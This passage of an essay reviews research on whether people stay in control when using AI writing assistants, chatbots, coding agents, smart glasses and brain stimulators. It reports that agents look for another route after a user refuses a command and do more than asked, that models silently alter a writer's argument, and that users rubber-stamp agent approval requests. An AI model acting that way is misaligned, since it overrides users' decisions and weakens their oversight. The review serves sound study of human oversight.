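| Experiment | Did the person's input affect the outcome? | Did the outcome match the intention? | Did the person feel in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham third hand (Bashford and Mehring) | No | In 80% of trials | 29 of 36 people did |
| Implant, decoded movement shown (Serino and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | In 94% of trials |
| Implant, opposite movement shown (same study) | Yes, in reverse | No | In 5% of trials |
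| Mock scanner that "inserts" numbers (The Psychologist) | Yes | Yes | Less than when the scanner "read" them |

*Brain stimulation technique alters human perception of physical control* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which researchers stimulated a region on the right side of the brain with electric currents or magnetic fields. People became better or worse at detecting outside interference in a computer task, depending on the form of stimulation. The study did not involve an implant, but it raises the possibility that a device stimulating such a region could affect the user's ability to notice what the device was doing.

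An older experiment, a 1992 study by Brasil-Neto and colleagues, influenced the choice itself. As Wegner and Wheatley describe it, the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the motor area on one side of the brain while people chose whether to move their left or right index finger. People tended to move the finger on the opposite side from the pulse, especially when they responded quickly, but still felt that they were choosing freely. Wegner and Wheatley caution that the researchers gave little detail on how they assessed this feeling.

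### How much a feeling of control is worth

Wegner and Wheatley concluded from their work that unconscious processes produce both the conscious thought and the action, and that people are mistaken to believe that the thought causes the action. Many philosophers reject this. *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* proposes an experiment in which people consciously decide when to flex a wrist and then flex it. If they can do this, their decision, or the corresponding brain activity, is a cause of the movement, just as a starting signal is in a reaction-time test. Wegner's data do not rule out that decisions cause movements in this way.

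According to van Acken's summary, Holly Andersen argues that having separate brain pathways for an action and for the experience of willing it would not mean that either pathway has no function. Vision has one pathway for recognising objects and another for guiding movement towards them, and both have a function. Nahmias (2002) criticises Wegner for treating conscious will as an illusion while still giving it an important place in moral life. Nahmias thinks that Wegner's theory, if true, would threaten the idea that people are free and responsible.

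The same critique of Wegner bears on the difference-making test. *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* rejects the principle that one event did not cause another if the second would have happened anyway. A woman who drives her brother to the airport has caused him to get there, even if a neighbour would otherwise have driven him. Likewise, a user's signal may have caused a robot to fetch a cup it would have fetched anyway. The user was then a cause of the result but did not control which result occurred, and the difference-making test is meant to detect that kind of control.

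Critics can also point out that these illusions require elaborate setups. Wegner and Wheatley needed an accomplice, a shared board and words timed to the second, and still got middling ratings. Such illusions don't prove that people are generally wrong about what they control, just as optical illusions don't prove that people generally see badly. A person who lifts a cup unaided has little reason to doubt who lifted it. Wegner and Wheatley acknowledge that the feeling of control often matches the real cause.

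This is a good reason to trust everyday experience, but it applies much less to people using AI. A predictive assistant recreates the laboratory conditions in normal use. Its suggestion appears just after the user has begun to think about the matter, its designers have trained it to fit what the user is likely to want, and the user can't see its calculations. These conditions can mislead users even when nobody intends to deceive them. In experiments with AI writing suggestions, some people's opinions shifted without their noticing.

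The implant user's answers allow a rough estimate of how strongly a feeling of control indicates actual control. Suppose one device always carries out the user's command, while a second ignores the user and guesses what they want. If people feel in control at the rates he reported for the virtual arm, users of the first device will say they felt in control 94% of the time. If the second device guesses right half the time, its users will say so about 50% of the time. Someone who initially considered the two devices equally likely should then raise the probability of the first from 50% to 65% after one such report. But if the second device guesses right 95% of the time, its users will report feeling in control 89% of the time, and one report raises the probability only to 51%.

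The calculation uses one man's rates and treats every wrong guess as a reversed movement, so the exact figures mean little, but the trend does not depend on them. A "no" remains informative because something has probably gone against the user's intention, while a "yes" becomes less informative as the machine's predictions improve. Users could make a "yes" somewhat more informative by occasionally asking for something they would normally never want.

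## Experiments with AI writing suggestions

Accepting her email program's suggestion may have made the woman undecided, but we can't tell from her case alone. Researchers can test for such effects by randomly giving some people an assistant, having others write alone, and comparing what the groups write and what they say they believe afterwards.

### An assistant with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to answer a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that showed suggested text in grey about a second and a half after they stopped typing. They could accept the text word by word with the tab key, ask for another suggestion or keep typing. For one group, the model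 had a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other, why it is bad.

In early trials, the model changed sides when a writer argued strongly against its instruction. The researchers prevented this by adding a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, so that the suggestions followed the opinion they had chosen, whatever the writer thought.

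Another 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. People who wrote alone criticised social media in 38% of their sentences and favoured it in 28%. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Paid volunteers might accept suggestions just to finish sooner, and this explains part of the result. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistants shifted posts by 0.38 when people finished within 160 seconds, and still by 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

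In a survey after the task, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. For the posts, it was about 0.5. The assistants changed what people wrote more than twice as much as they changed what people said they believed, so someone who read only the posts would overestimate how far the writers' minds had changed.

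Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose side the assistant took, and 30% of those it opposed, thought the suggestions were unbalanced. But the experiment covered only one topic, which the researchers chose partly because few people have entrenched views on it.

### Political topics, and warnings that failed

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to political topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs.

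In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. The survey that followed also asked about unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. An average difference of this size could result if half the people moved one step, say from "not sure" to a mild yes, and the other half didn't move. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list.

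The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. These users chose to decline, so they were not a random group. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, the users who declined would have started further than average from the assistant's position, which would tend to hide a shift towards it.

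To address this kind of problem, the second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The AI assistant, GPT-4, was set to lean liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw such suggestions shifted their opinions towards the assistant's position, while people who wrote alone did not.

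The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started and told others immediately after they wrote, but neither reduced the shift. About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that it had influenced them.

Naaman, one of the researchers, points out in the same article that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania can be enough to change the outcome of an election. That is a reason to take small effects seriously, but an opinion given shortly after writing an essay may not carry over to a vote. The experiments did not test whether the shift lasts for weeks or whether daily use would make it larger.

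### Why a suggestion might change a view

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, and mentioned several candidates. Two are forms of self-persuasion. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written because a mismatch is uncomfortable, or they may infer their opinion from the text, as they would infer someone else's. A third candidate resembles anchoring, in which an idea people meet early shifts their later judgement towards it. On this account, the assistant's points come to mind first when people answer the survey. Suggestions may also displace the writer's own next thought, so that the writer never includes arguments they would otherwise have come up with.

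The group that read the list saw the same arguments and then also wrote an essay, yet their views shifted less than those of people who received the suggestions. This difference helps to separate these explanations from ordinary persuasion by argument. But unlike the list, the suggestions appeared while people were writing, continued their sentences and could be accepted with a keypress. The comparison can't show which of these features mattered.

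The failed debriefing is some evidence against the idea that people infer their opinions from their text, because people who learn that a biased program helped write their essay should stop treating it as a sign of what they think. However, most participants did not believe that the program had affected their essay, so they may have seen nothing to correct.

Self-persuasion is harder to apply to the people who accepted none of the assistant's words, unless they restated its points in their own. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found signs that writers do this. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, playing each person a recording of their session. One man said that when a suggestion appeared, he stopped composing and started reading. Another participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits,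 but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". A third disliked the assistant's cheerful view and wrote against it, but still wrote about the topics it had raised.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. If the same program had responded to the pauses of people writing alone, it would have shown suggestions for 72 seconds. The difference suggests that people spent at least 37 seconds of the roughly four-minute task evaluating the assistant's suggestions.

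The odds that an essay covered a topic were four times as high if the writer had seen a suggestion about it, and 1.65 times as high when counting only the text people wrote themselves. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because a language model continues what the writer has begun, so someone who writes about bullying will get more suggestions about bullying. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected.

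An experimenter could help to separate the mechanisms by asking a random half of the participants to rebut every suggestion. If people persuade themselves by writing, these participants should move away from the assistant's position, but if its points affect them merely by coming to mind, they should move towards it.

### What ordinary assistants change

The experiments with biased models show what is possible more than what usually happens, since most companies don't secretly instruct a writing assistant to oppose the death penalty. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100, and for each proposal listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph.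 A model then used the rating, the list or the paragraph to write its own version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion.

The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. Yet when 10,017 other people read the paragraphs without knowing their origin, the AI versions made the writers seem more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8 points. The writers had generally said they would not want an AI to make their political views look more extreme.

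All three models shifted the impression of the writers in the same direction, even when the writers had supplied a full paragraph. This counts against the objection that a writer's own paragraph may be a poor standard, though the objection could hold for some writers, such as someone with firm views who writes hesitantly and might come across more accurately with help.

Here too, warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference. That conclusion may be premature, since writers can't tell from a general warning whether a particular paragraph overstates their view.

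The researchers had more success when they changed the system so that the model wrote several versions and a second program chose the one that best matched the writer's stance. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but writers preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. A company that wants people to use its assistant has little reason to make that change.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a change in the opposite direction. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who had it write much of the essay than among people without a chatbot. If 30 in 100 essays had been neutral without it, about 51 would have been with heavy use. Only about 27 people used it this heavily,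 and because they chose to, they may have cared less about the question to begin with. The two results may also differ because the British writers had told the model their position, while a chatbot asked for an essay on money and happiness may not have been given one.

An AI model asked only to correct grammar can still change a writer's argument. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each. One student had concluded that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready. In the grammar-corrected version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and the "perhaps" was gone. The conclusion that America was not ready remained, although it no longer followed. A writer who has asked only for corrected grammar has little reason to check the argument, so they may not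 notice and reject an unwanted change to it. The models were their companies' smaller, cheaper ones, and stronger models may edit more carefully.

The models' revisions took the essays in much the same direction, unlike the students' own revisions. In the British study, too, readers' impressions of the AI versions varied less than those of the writers' own paragraphs on 22 of 29 measures. Writers who had sounded unsure gained far more apparent confidence from the AI than those who already sounded confident. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and others, who found that AI suggestions move writing from other cultures towards Western styles. Each writer may be content with the result but cannot tell from their own text that others are getting similar ones.

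### Text that people sign but do not feel they own

Writers in Bhat and colleagues' interviews felt fully in control because they could reject or change any suggestion. Feeling in control of a text differs from feeling that it is one's own. The heavy users in the essay experiment were as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone, but found them less creative and much less in their own voice.

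*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes an online study in which 176 people wrote an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions. On a seven-point scale, they rated their sense of ownership about 0.85 to 1 point lower for the two texts written with AI. Part of this difference could come from the tasks, since an email to a colleague may feel more personal than a business proposal. When the suggestions imitated the participant's earlier writing, the sense of ownership rose by about 0.43 points, and the share of AI text also rose by five percentage points.

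People also put their names to text that they don't feel they wrote. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) report two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people used GPT-3 for personal writing such as postcards. Participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of the AI's text, but often did not say publicly that an AI had written it. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. Tailoring the text to their style did not change the mismatch between what they felt and what they declared. Politicians who use speechwriters do something similar, but people expect a politician to have a speechwriter and don't expect a friend to have one for a postcard.

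### Origination when people accept every word

In all these experiments, people could refuse every suggestion. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants argued that the assistant had not influenced him because he had rejected some of its suggestions. This argument is weak because an opinion is more than a collection of sentences that a person agrees with.

Suppose a woman agrees with four arguments for social media and four against it. If an assistant suggests only the arguments against, she will have no reason to veto any of them, and she will produce a critical essay in which she believes every line. An assistant that suggested only the arguments in favour would lead her to a favourable essay that she believed just as fully. Her veto works in both cases, but the assistant determines which side she takes. Without the assistant, she would have had to decide which arguments mattered most, and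 she might have concluded that they balance.

Random assignment works like an input-swap test on the machine's side. The researchers changed the assistant and kept the people the same on average, and the answers changed. For every hundred people who used the favourable assistant in the 2023 experiment, about ten more said that social media is good than would have if they had written alone. The experiment cannot identify the people whose answers the assistant changed, and the awareness results suggest that most of them could not tell that it had.

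Memory may not help people notice that an AI writing assistant has changed their opinions. After the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought of social media before it. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about equal, but the assistants shifted participants' recollections of them by 14% of a standard deviation. The effect is small but consistent with the choice-blindness experiments.

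In a more extreme condition of the British study, the model received only the writer's rating, one of 101 numbers and so at most 6.7 bits of information, and had to come up with all the reasons itself. The writers had already given their own reasons in their paragraphs, yet here too they preferred the model's version more often than not. They had directed the AI by telling it which side to take and how strongly, and then approved its reasons.

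Participants in these experiments mostly did not notice that the assistant had a side, whereas a newspaper reader can usually find out her paper's politics and buy a different one. This difference matters because a sceptic could reply that people get most of their arguments from others, and that nobody thinks a newspaper reader has lost control of her opinions. Bhat and colleagues also make the comparison with newspapers, citing research on how the press influences what people think about. Whether views acquired from an assistant in this way can still be the writer's own is a philosophical question that these experiments can't settle.

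### Writing one's own view first

Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his. His team's experiments did not test this personal habit. It does ensure that whatever he has written down came from him and not the AI, and it gives him something to compare the AI's version with.

The closest test is *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which asked 60 people for arguments supporting a claim about health. Half used GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write at least three ideas of their own first. Those who started alone had ideas less similar to the AI's (a similarity score of 0.65, compared with 0.90) and felt more autonomy and ownership. Some of this difference in similarity was inevitable, because people can't copy suggestions they haven't seen. The experiment did not measure whether the AI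 changed what participants believed.

Other results suggest that the protection would be partial. The British writers had all written their own paragraph first, and most still preferred a version that made them look more extreme. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad before they saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. People may hold political opinions more firmly than impressions of faces, however.

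Committing to an opinion before writing might help people resist an assistant's influence. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for participants' opinions before the writing task because they worried that people who had stated an opinion would feel committed to it. In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, people's opinions shifted even though they had stated them beforehand, but they had done so in a survey weeks earlier, without writing out their reasons.

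In a direct test, researchers would ask a random half of the people using an opinionated assistant to write out their view and reasons before the assistant is switched on, then compare how far each half's views shift. They would also need to survey participants again later, since people might repeat what they had written just to seem consistent.

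## Records and tests of how people follow everyday AI assistants

In the writing experiments, researchers chose the assistant and the topic, and each session was short. Companies that run AI assistants have records of how people use them all day for their own tasks. These records can show how often users overrule an assistant or accept its work, but they rarely show what a user wanted beforehand. Researchers have therefore also tested people with an AI that is designed to be wrong sometimes, so that the researchers know when a user should have overruled it.

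### Decisions handed over in conversation

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at the time for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study defines a situation as disempowering to the extent that people's beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Deferring to someone or losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, does not count by itself.

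Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user. They rated a conversation as severe for beliefs if the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, for value judgements if the user systematically left moral questions to the AI, and for actions if the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life. Asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild.

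One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as technical help, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a program that rated everything "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

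Severe cases were rare, occurring in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Mild cases occurred in one conversation in 50 to 70. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. They made up less than 1% of conversations on software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

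These are shares of conversations, not of people. If severe "action" cases were spread randomly across conversations, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 15% chance of at least one such case. The cases are probably concentrated among a few users who keep returning for instructions, but the researchers looked at each conversation separately and could not check this.

Users mostly asked for the responses they got. In one group of conversations, they repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude wrote complete messages, with emojis, and advised waiting three or four hours before sending them. Claude chose the words, and users could veto any of them but seldom objected.

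Users also tended to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when the transcript contained signs, often expressions of regret, that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then told it "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave high ratings. A good rating is therefore weak evidence that the user stayed in control, especially when the AI has misled them.

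In the rated sample, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters, or different people may have started giving ratings.

A classifier that reads transcripts cannot distinguish users who direct the chatbot from users who ratify its suggestions in the cases where the difference matters most. Suppose two people ask for a message ending a relationship, and both reply "perfect" to the draft. Their transcripts could be identical even if one decided months ago and wanted help with the wording, while the other was unsure until the draft made the matter sound settled. The classifier also has no record of what happens next, so a user who thanks the chatbot and then sends something else looks like one who sent the draft. Some users who regret a message will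 never tell the chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues treat their count of actual harm as a minimum.

### Approving what an agent does

AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands and editing files. Many ask the user's permission first, which leaves a record of each approval. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked before each action unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

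Many users turn off approval requests. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information.

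Claude Code also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops, the user chose between approaches that Claude Code had listed.

Anthropic infers that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but the interruption figures are weak evidence for it. New users can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval, so they have less need to interrupt. The two groups may also consist of different kinds of people, since those who disliked giving the agent more freedom may have quit before their 750th session. And the record doesn't show whether experienced users were paying attention during the 91% of turns they did not interrupt.

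### Trust or rubber-stamping

Users who approve 97% of commands may do so because they have learned that nearly all of them are harmless, or they may be clicking without reading. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were harmful. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. This habit is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2012 in which few people paid attention to the permission screens that appear when they install an app.

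Approving a command without reading it can be sensible. Suppose that checking a command takes ten seconds and always catches a harmful one, and that one command in 10,000 is harmful. If the harm would take an hour to repair, checking saves an average of about a third of a second per command, which is not worth the ten seconds. If the command could destroy a database that took 1,000 hours to build, checking saves an average of six minutes. People whose trust is well placed should therefore check more carefully when more is at stake, rather than approve everything.

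To tell them apart, researchers need to know how often people refuse harmful actions compared with harmless ones. Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, who did programming work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through, the test replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

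Ordinary users refuse 3% of all requests. If the testers refused typical requests at the same rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a typical one, so they were not approving entirely blindly. After 50 requests, they were hardly more likely to refuse the dangerous command than a typical one, as would be expected if they were approving requests without checking them.

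The testers risked none of their own work, and people may be more careful with their own files. Part of the decline could also come from people who click quickly and so get through more requests in a session. Anthropic published the figures to argue for its automatic reviewer, a program that blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests wear people out, but notes that the reviewer still let 11% through.

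The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users do not approve everything an agent proposes. They may reject plans more often than other requests because plans tell them more. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user very little, while plans are among the most informative things that agents present. Users are also more likely to have a view about how to approach a task than about a particular command, and some will have rejected a plan simply to improve it. The same person may therefore direct the task but approve its steps without checking them, which fails when a step does something that was not in the plan.

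*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and finds that weaknesses in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups. A request to run a script, for example, may show only the script's name, but approving it authorises whatever code is inside. Because people file such reports when something has gone wrong, these counts don't measure how often approval works.

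A user who refuses to let an agent run a command may still not prevent the result, unless they recognise the next command as another way to reach it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way forward after a refusal. Its participants also described agents that did more than they were asked while staying inside the folders they had been given access to.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that could separate trust from rubber-stamping more clearly. During a simulated working day, an agent deliberately goes beyond what the user requested. The researchers compare approval of each action, rules that participants set in advance, and automated review. They count both the excessive actions blocked and the necessary actions completed, because approving everything or refusing everything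 would give a perfect score on one count and zero on the other.

Users often cannot choose between these arrangements. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial agents, the only alternative to frequent requests is often an AI reviewer that users may have little or no control over. In August 2026, Anthropic made its reviewer the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans for individuals and small teams, though users who had already set a different default kept it. The reviewer may well prevent more damage than tired users did. It also means that a program now makes most of the decisions to block an action, under rules that the company wrote and users can add to.

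### Following answers that are wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" for a more thorough version, in which people adopt the AI's judgement as their own with little scrutiny. They ran three main experiments with short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

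In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven such puzzles alone, and 238 others could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. They were also more confident in their answers than people working alone, at 77% on average compared with 65%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

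People who consulted a wrong chatbot gave its answer 79.8% of the time, but this overstates the chatbot's effect because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while those with access to a wrong chatbot got 31.5%, a drop of about 14 points. They opened the chat on only 53% of those puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect when people left it closed, then in about 27 of every 100 consultations the person gave a wrong answer but would have been right without the chatbot. Some of the others may have reached the same wrong answer first and taken the chatbot's reply as confirmation, which is a mistake but hardly a surrender to the chatbot.

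The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles correctly, but followed the AI's wrong answers about as often as people without a time limit (72.3% and 74.6%). In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback.

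| Puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People with money and feedback also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still did much worse than they could without one. Shaw and Nave always offered the money and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which helped. The feedback may have accounted for much of the improvement, because it would soon have revealed that the chatbot was unreliable. Everyday users rarely get such feedback on, for example, the emails they send.

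Another set of experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), varied the money at stake. With money at stake, people asked the AI for advice less often, and those who could get advice answered more questions correctly. But having advice available nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even when the advice was wrong, and money did not restore them to the level seen without AI. Users who have lost the habit of saying "I don't know" can reject an assistant's answer only when they have another one ready.

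These results do not prove that people defer foolishly. The participants had little reason to expect a chatbot to fail at half of a set of short puzzles, and it is reasonable to follow a usually correct assistant most of the time. People who trusted AI more did follow wrong answers more often, and in the first experiment people who scored higher on a reasoning test followed them less. The experiments mainly measure how well users reject an assistant's answers when those answers are wrong, and they only cover questions with one correct answer. When someone asks what to say to a former partner, there may be no error to catch, and a user who would spot a wrong sum could still adopt the assistant's preference.

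### Assistants that speak first

All of these users had asked the AI for something. A wearable assistant with a camera and a microphone could speak unprompted, for instance to suggest a walk or warn that the wearer has picked up the wrong medicine. The assistant would then also choose which questions to raise with the wearer.

*VisionClaw* (2026) describes smart glasses that continuously send what the wearer sees to an AI agent, which can send email, shop online and operate household devices. Four members of the research team wore them in daily life in February and March 2026. They recorded 555 exchanges over 55 days of use, counting only those the wearer began by speaking. The agent gave an unprompted warning once, when a wearer was about to buy something already in the shopping cart.

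Wearers who began an exchange did not decide everything that followed. The agent took an average of 3.2 actions per spoken command, and 29% of commands led to four or more. The wearers still checked important emails and purchases on a screen. Without one, they found it hard to tell whether a task was still running or had silently failed, so they did not always know whether there was still a task to stop.

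In a laboratory test of the same glasses, 12 people rated their control higher when the agent carried out tasks for them than when the glasses could only see and talk, and they had to finish the tasks by hand. They completed 85% of the tasks with the agent and 98% without it, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. As in the experiments on felt agency, the ratings show that help can make people feel more in control, but they don't measure how much control people actually had.

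An assistant can also start a conversation and leave the decisions to the user. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) describes a two-week study of PITCH, a chatbot that messaged people on Slack each morning to ask about their plans and each evening to help them reflect on the day. The users made their own plans, but the chatbot's questions may have influenced them. It is impossible to tell from a record of the conversations alone whether they did.

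Researchers have measured very little about whether the wearer or the AI is in control when a wearable speaks unprompted. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, leaves to future research whether wearers can notice, correct and cancel mistaken help while continuing what they are doing. It argues that this would be more informative than the rate at which they accept suggestions. The total number of suggestions is even less informative than that rate. In *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026), 20 students wore a health monitor for 96 hours and exchanged messages with an AI about their readings. The system gave 1,976 recommendations, but that number does not show how many the students followed, or how many described something they were going to do anyway.

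To show what wearers would have done without its suggestions, a wearable could withhold a random half of them and record what the wearers do in both cases. Suppose wearers take a walk within an hour of 40% of the suggestions to do so, and within an hour of 35% of the moments when the device withheld one. The acceptance rate would be 40%, but the suggestions would have changed what wearers did only about five times in a hundred.

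## What patients with brain stimulators report about themselves

A brain stimulator's influence is harder for a patient to resist than a suggestion from smart glasses to take a walk, because the current can alter the mood in which the patient decides whether to object. Most of what we know about living with this influence comes from interviews with patients and, in some cases, their relatives.

### How doctors and devices set the stimulation

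In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and run a wire under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator, usually in the chest. The stimulator sends electrical pulses to the electrodes many times a second. Most recipients have Parkinson's disease or another movement disorder. Doctors also offer DBS to some people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) that has not responded to drugs or therapy. Their intrusive thoughts and repeated acts, such as washing or checking, can fill most of the day.

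A clinician chooses the strength and frequency of the pulses. With a conventional stimulator, these settings stay the same until someone changes them. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* calls such devices "open loop" and points out that their feedback comes from the patient's own assessment. If the patient doesn't notice an effect or doesn't mention it, the clinician has little reason to adjust the settings.

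In closed-loop stimulation, also called adaptive stimulation, the electrodes also record brain activity, and a program changes the current in response. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* describes a commercial version that tracks beta power, the strength of a brain rhythm that tends to rise when patients are stiff and slow. The clinician sets two thresholds. The current increases while beta power is above the upper threshold, decreases while it is below the lower one, and stays constant in between. The clinician set this rule weeks earlier, from options the manufacturer provided. Neither the patient nor the clinician makes a decision when the current changes, and the patient may not know it has changed.

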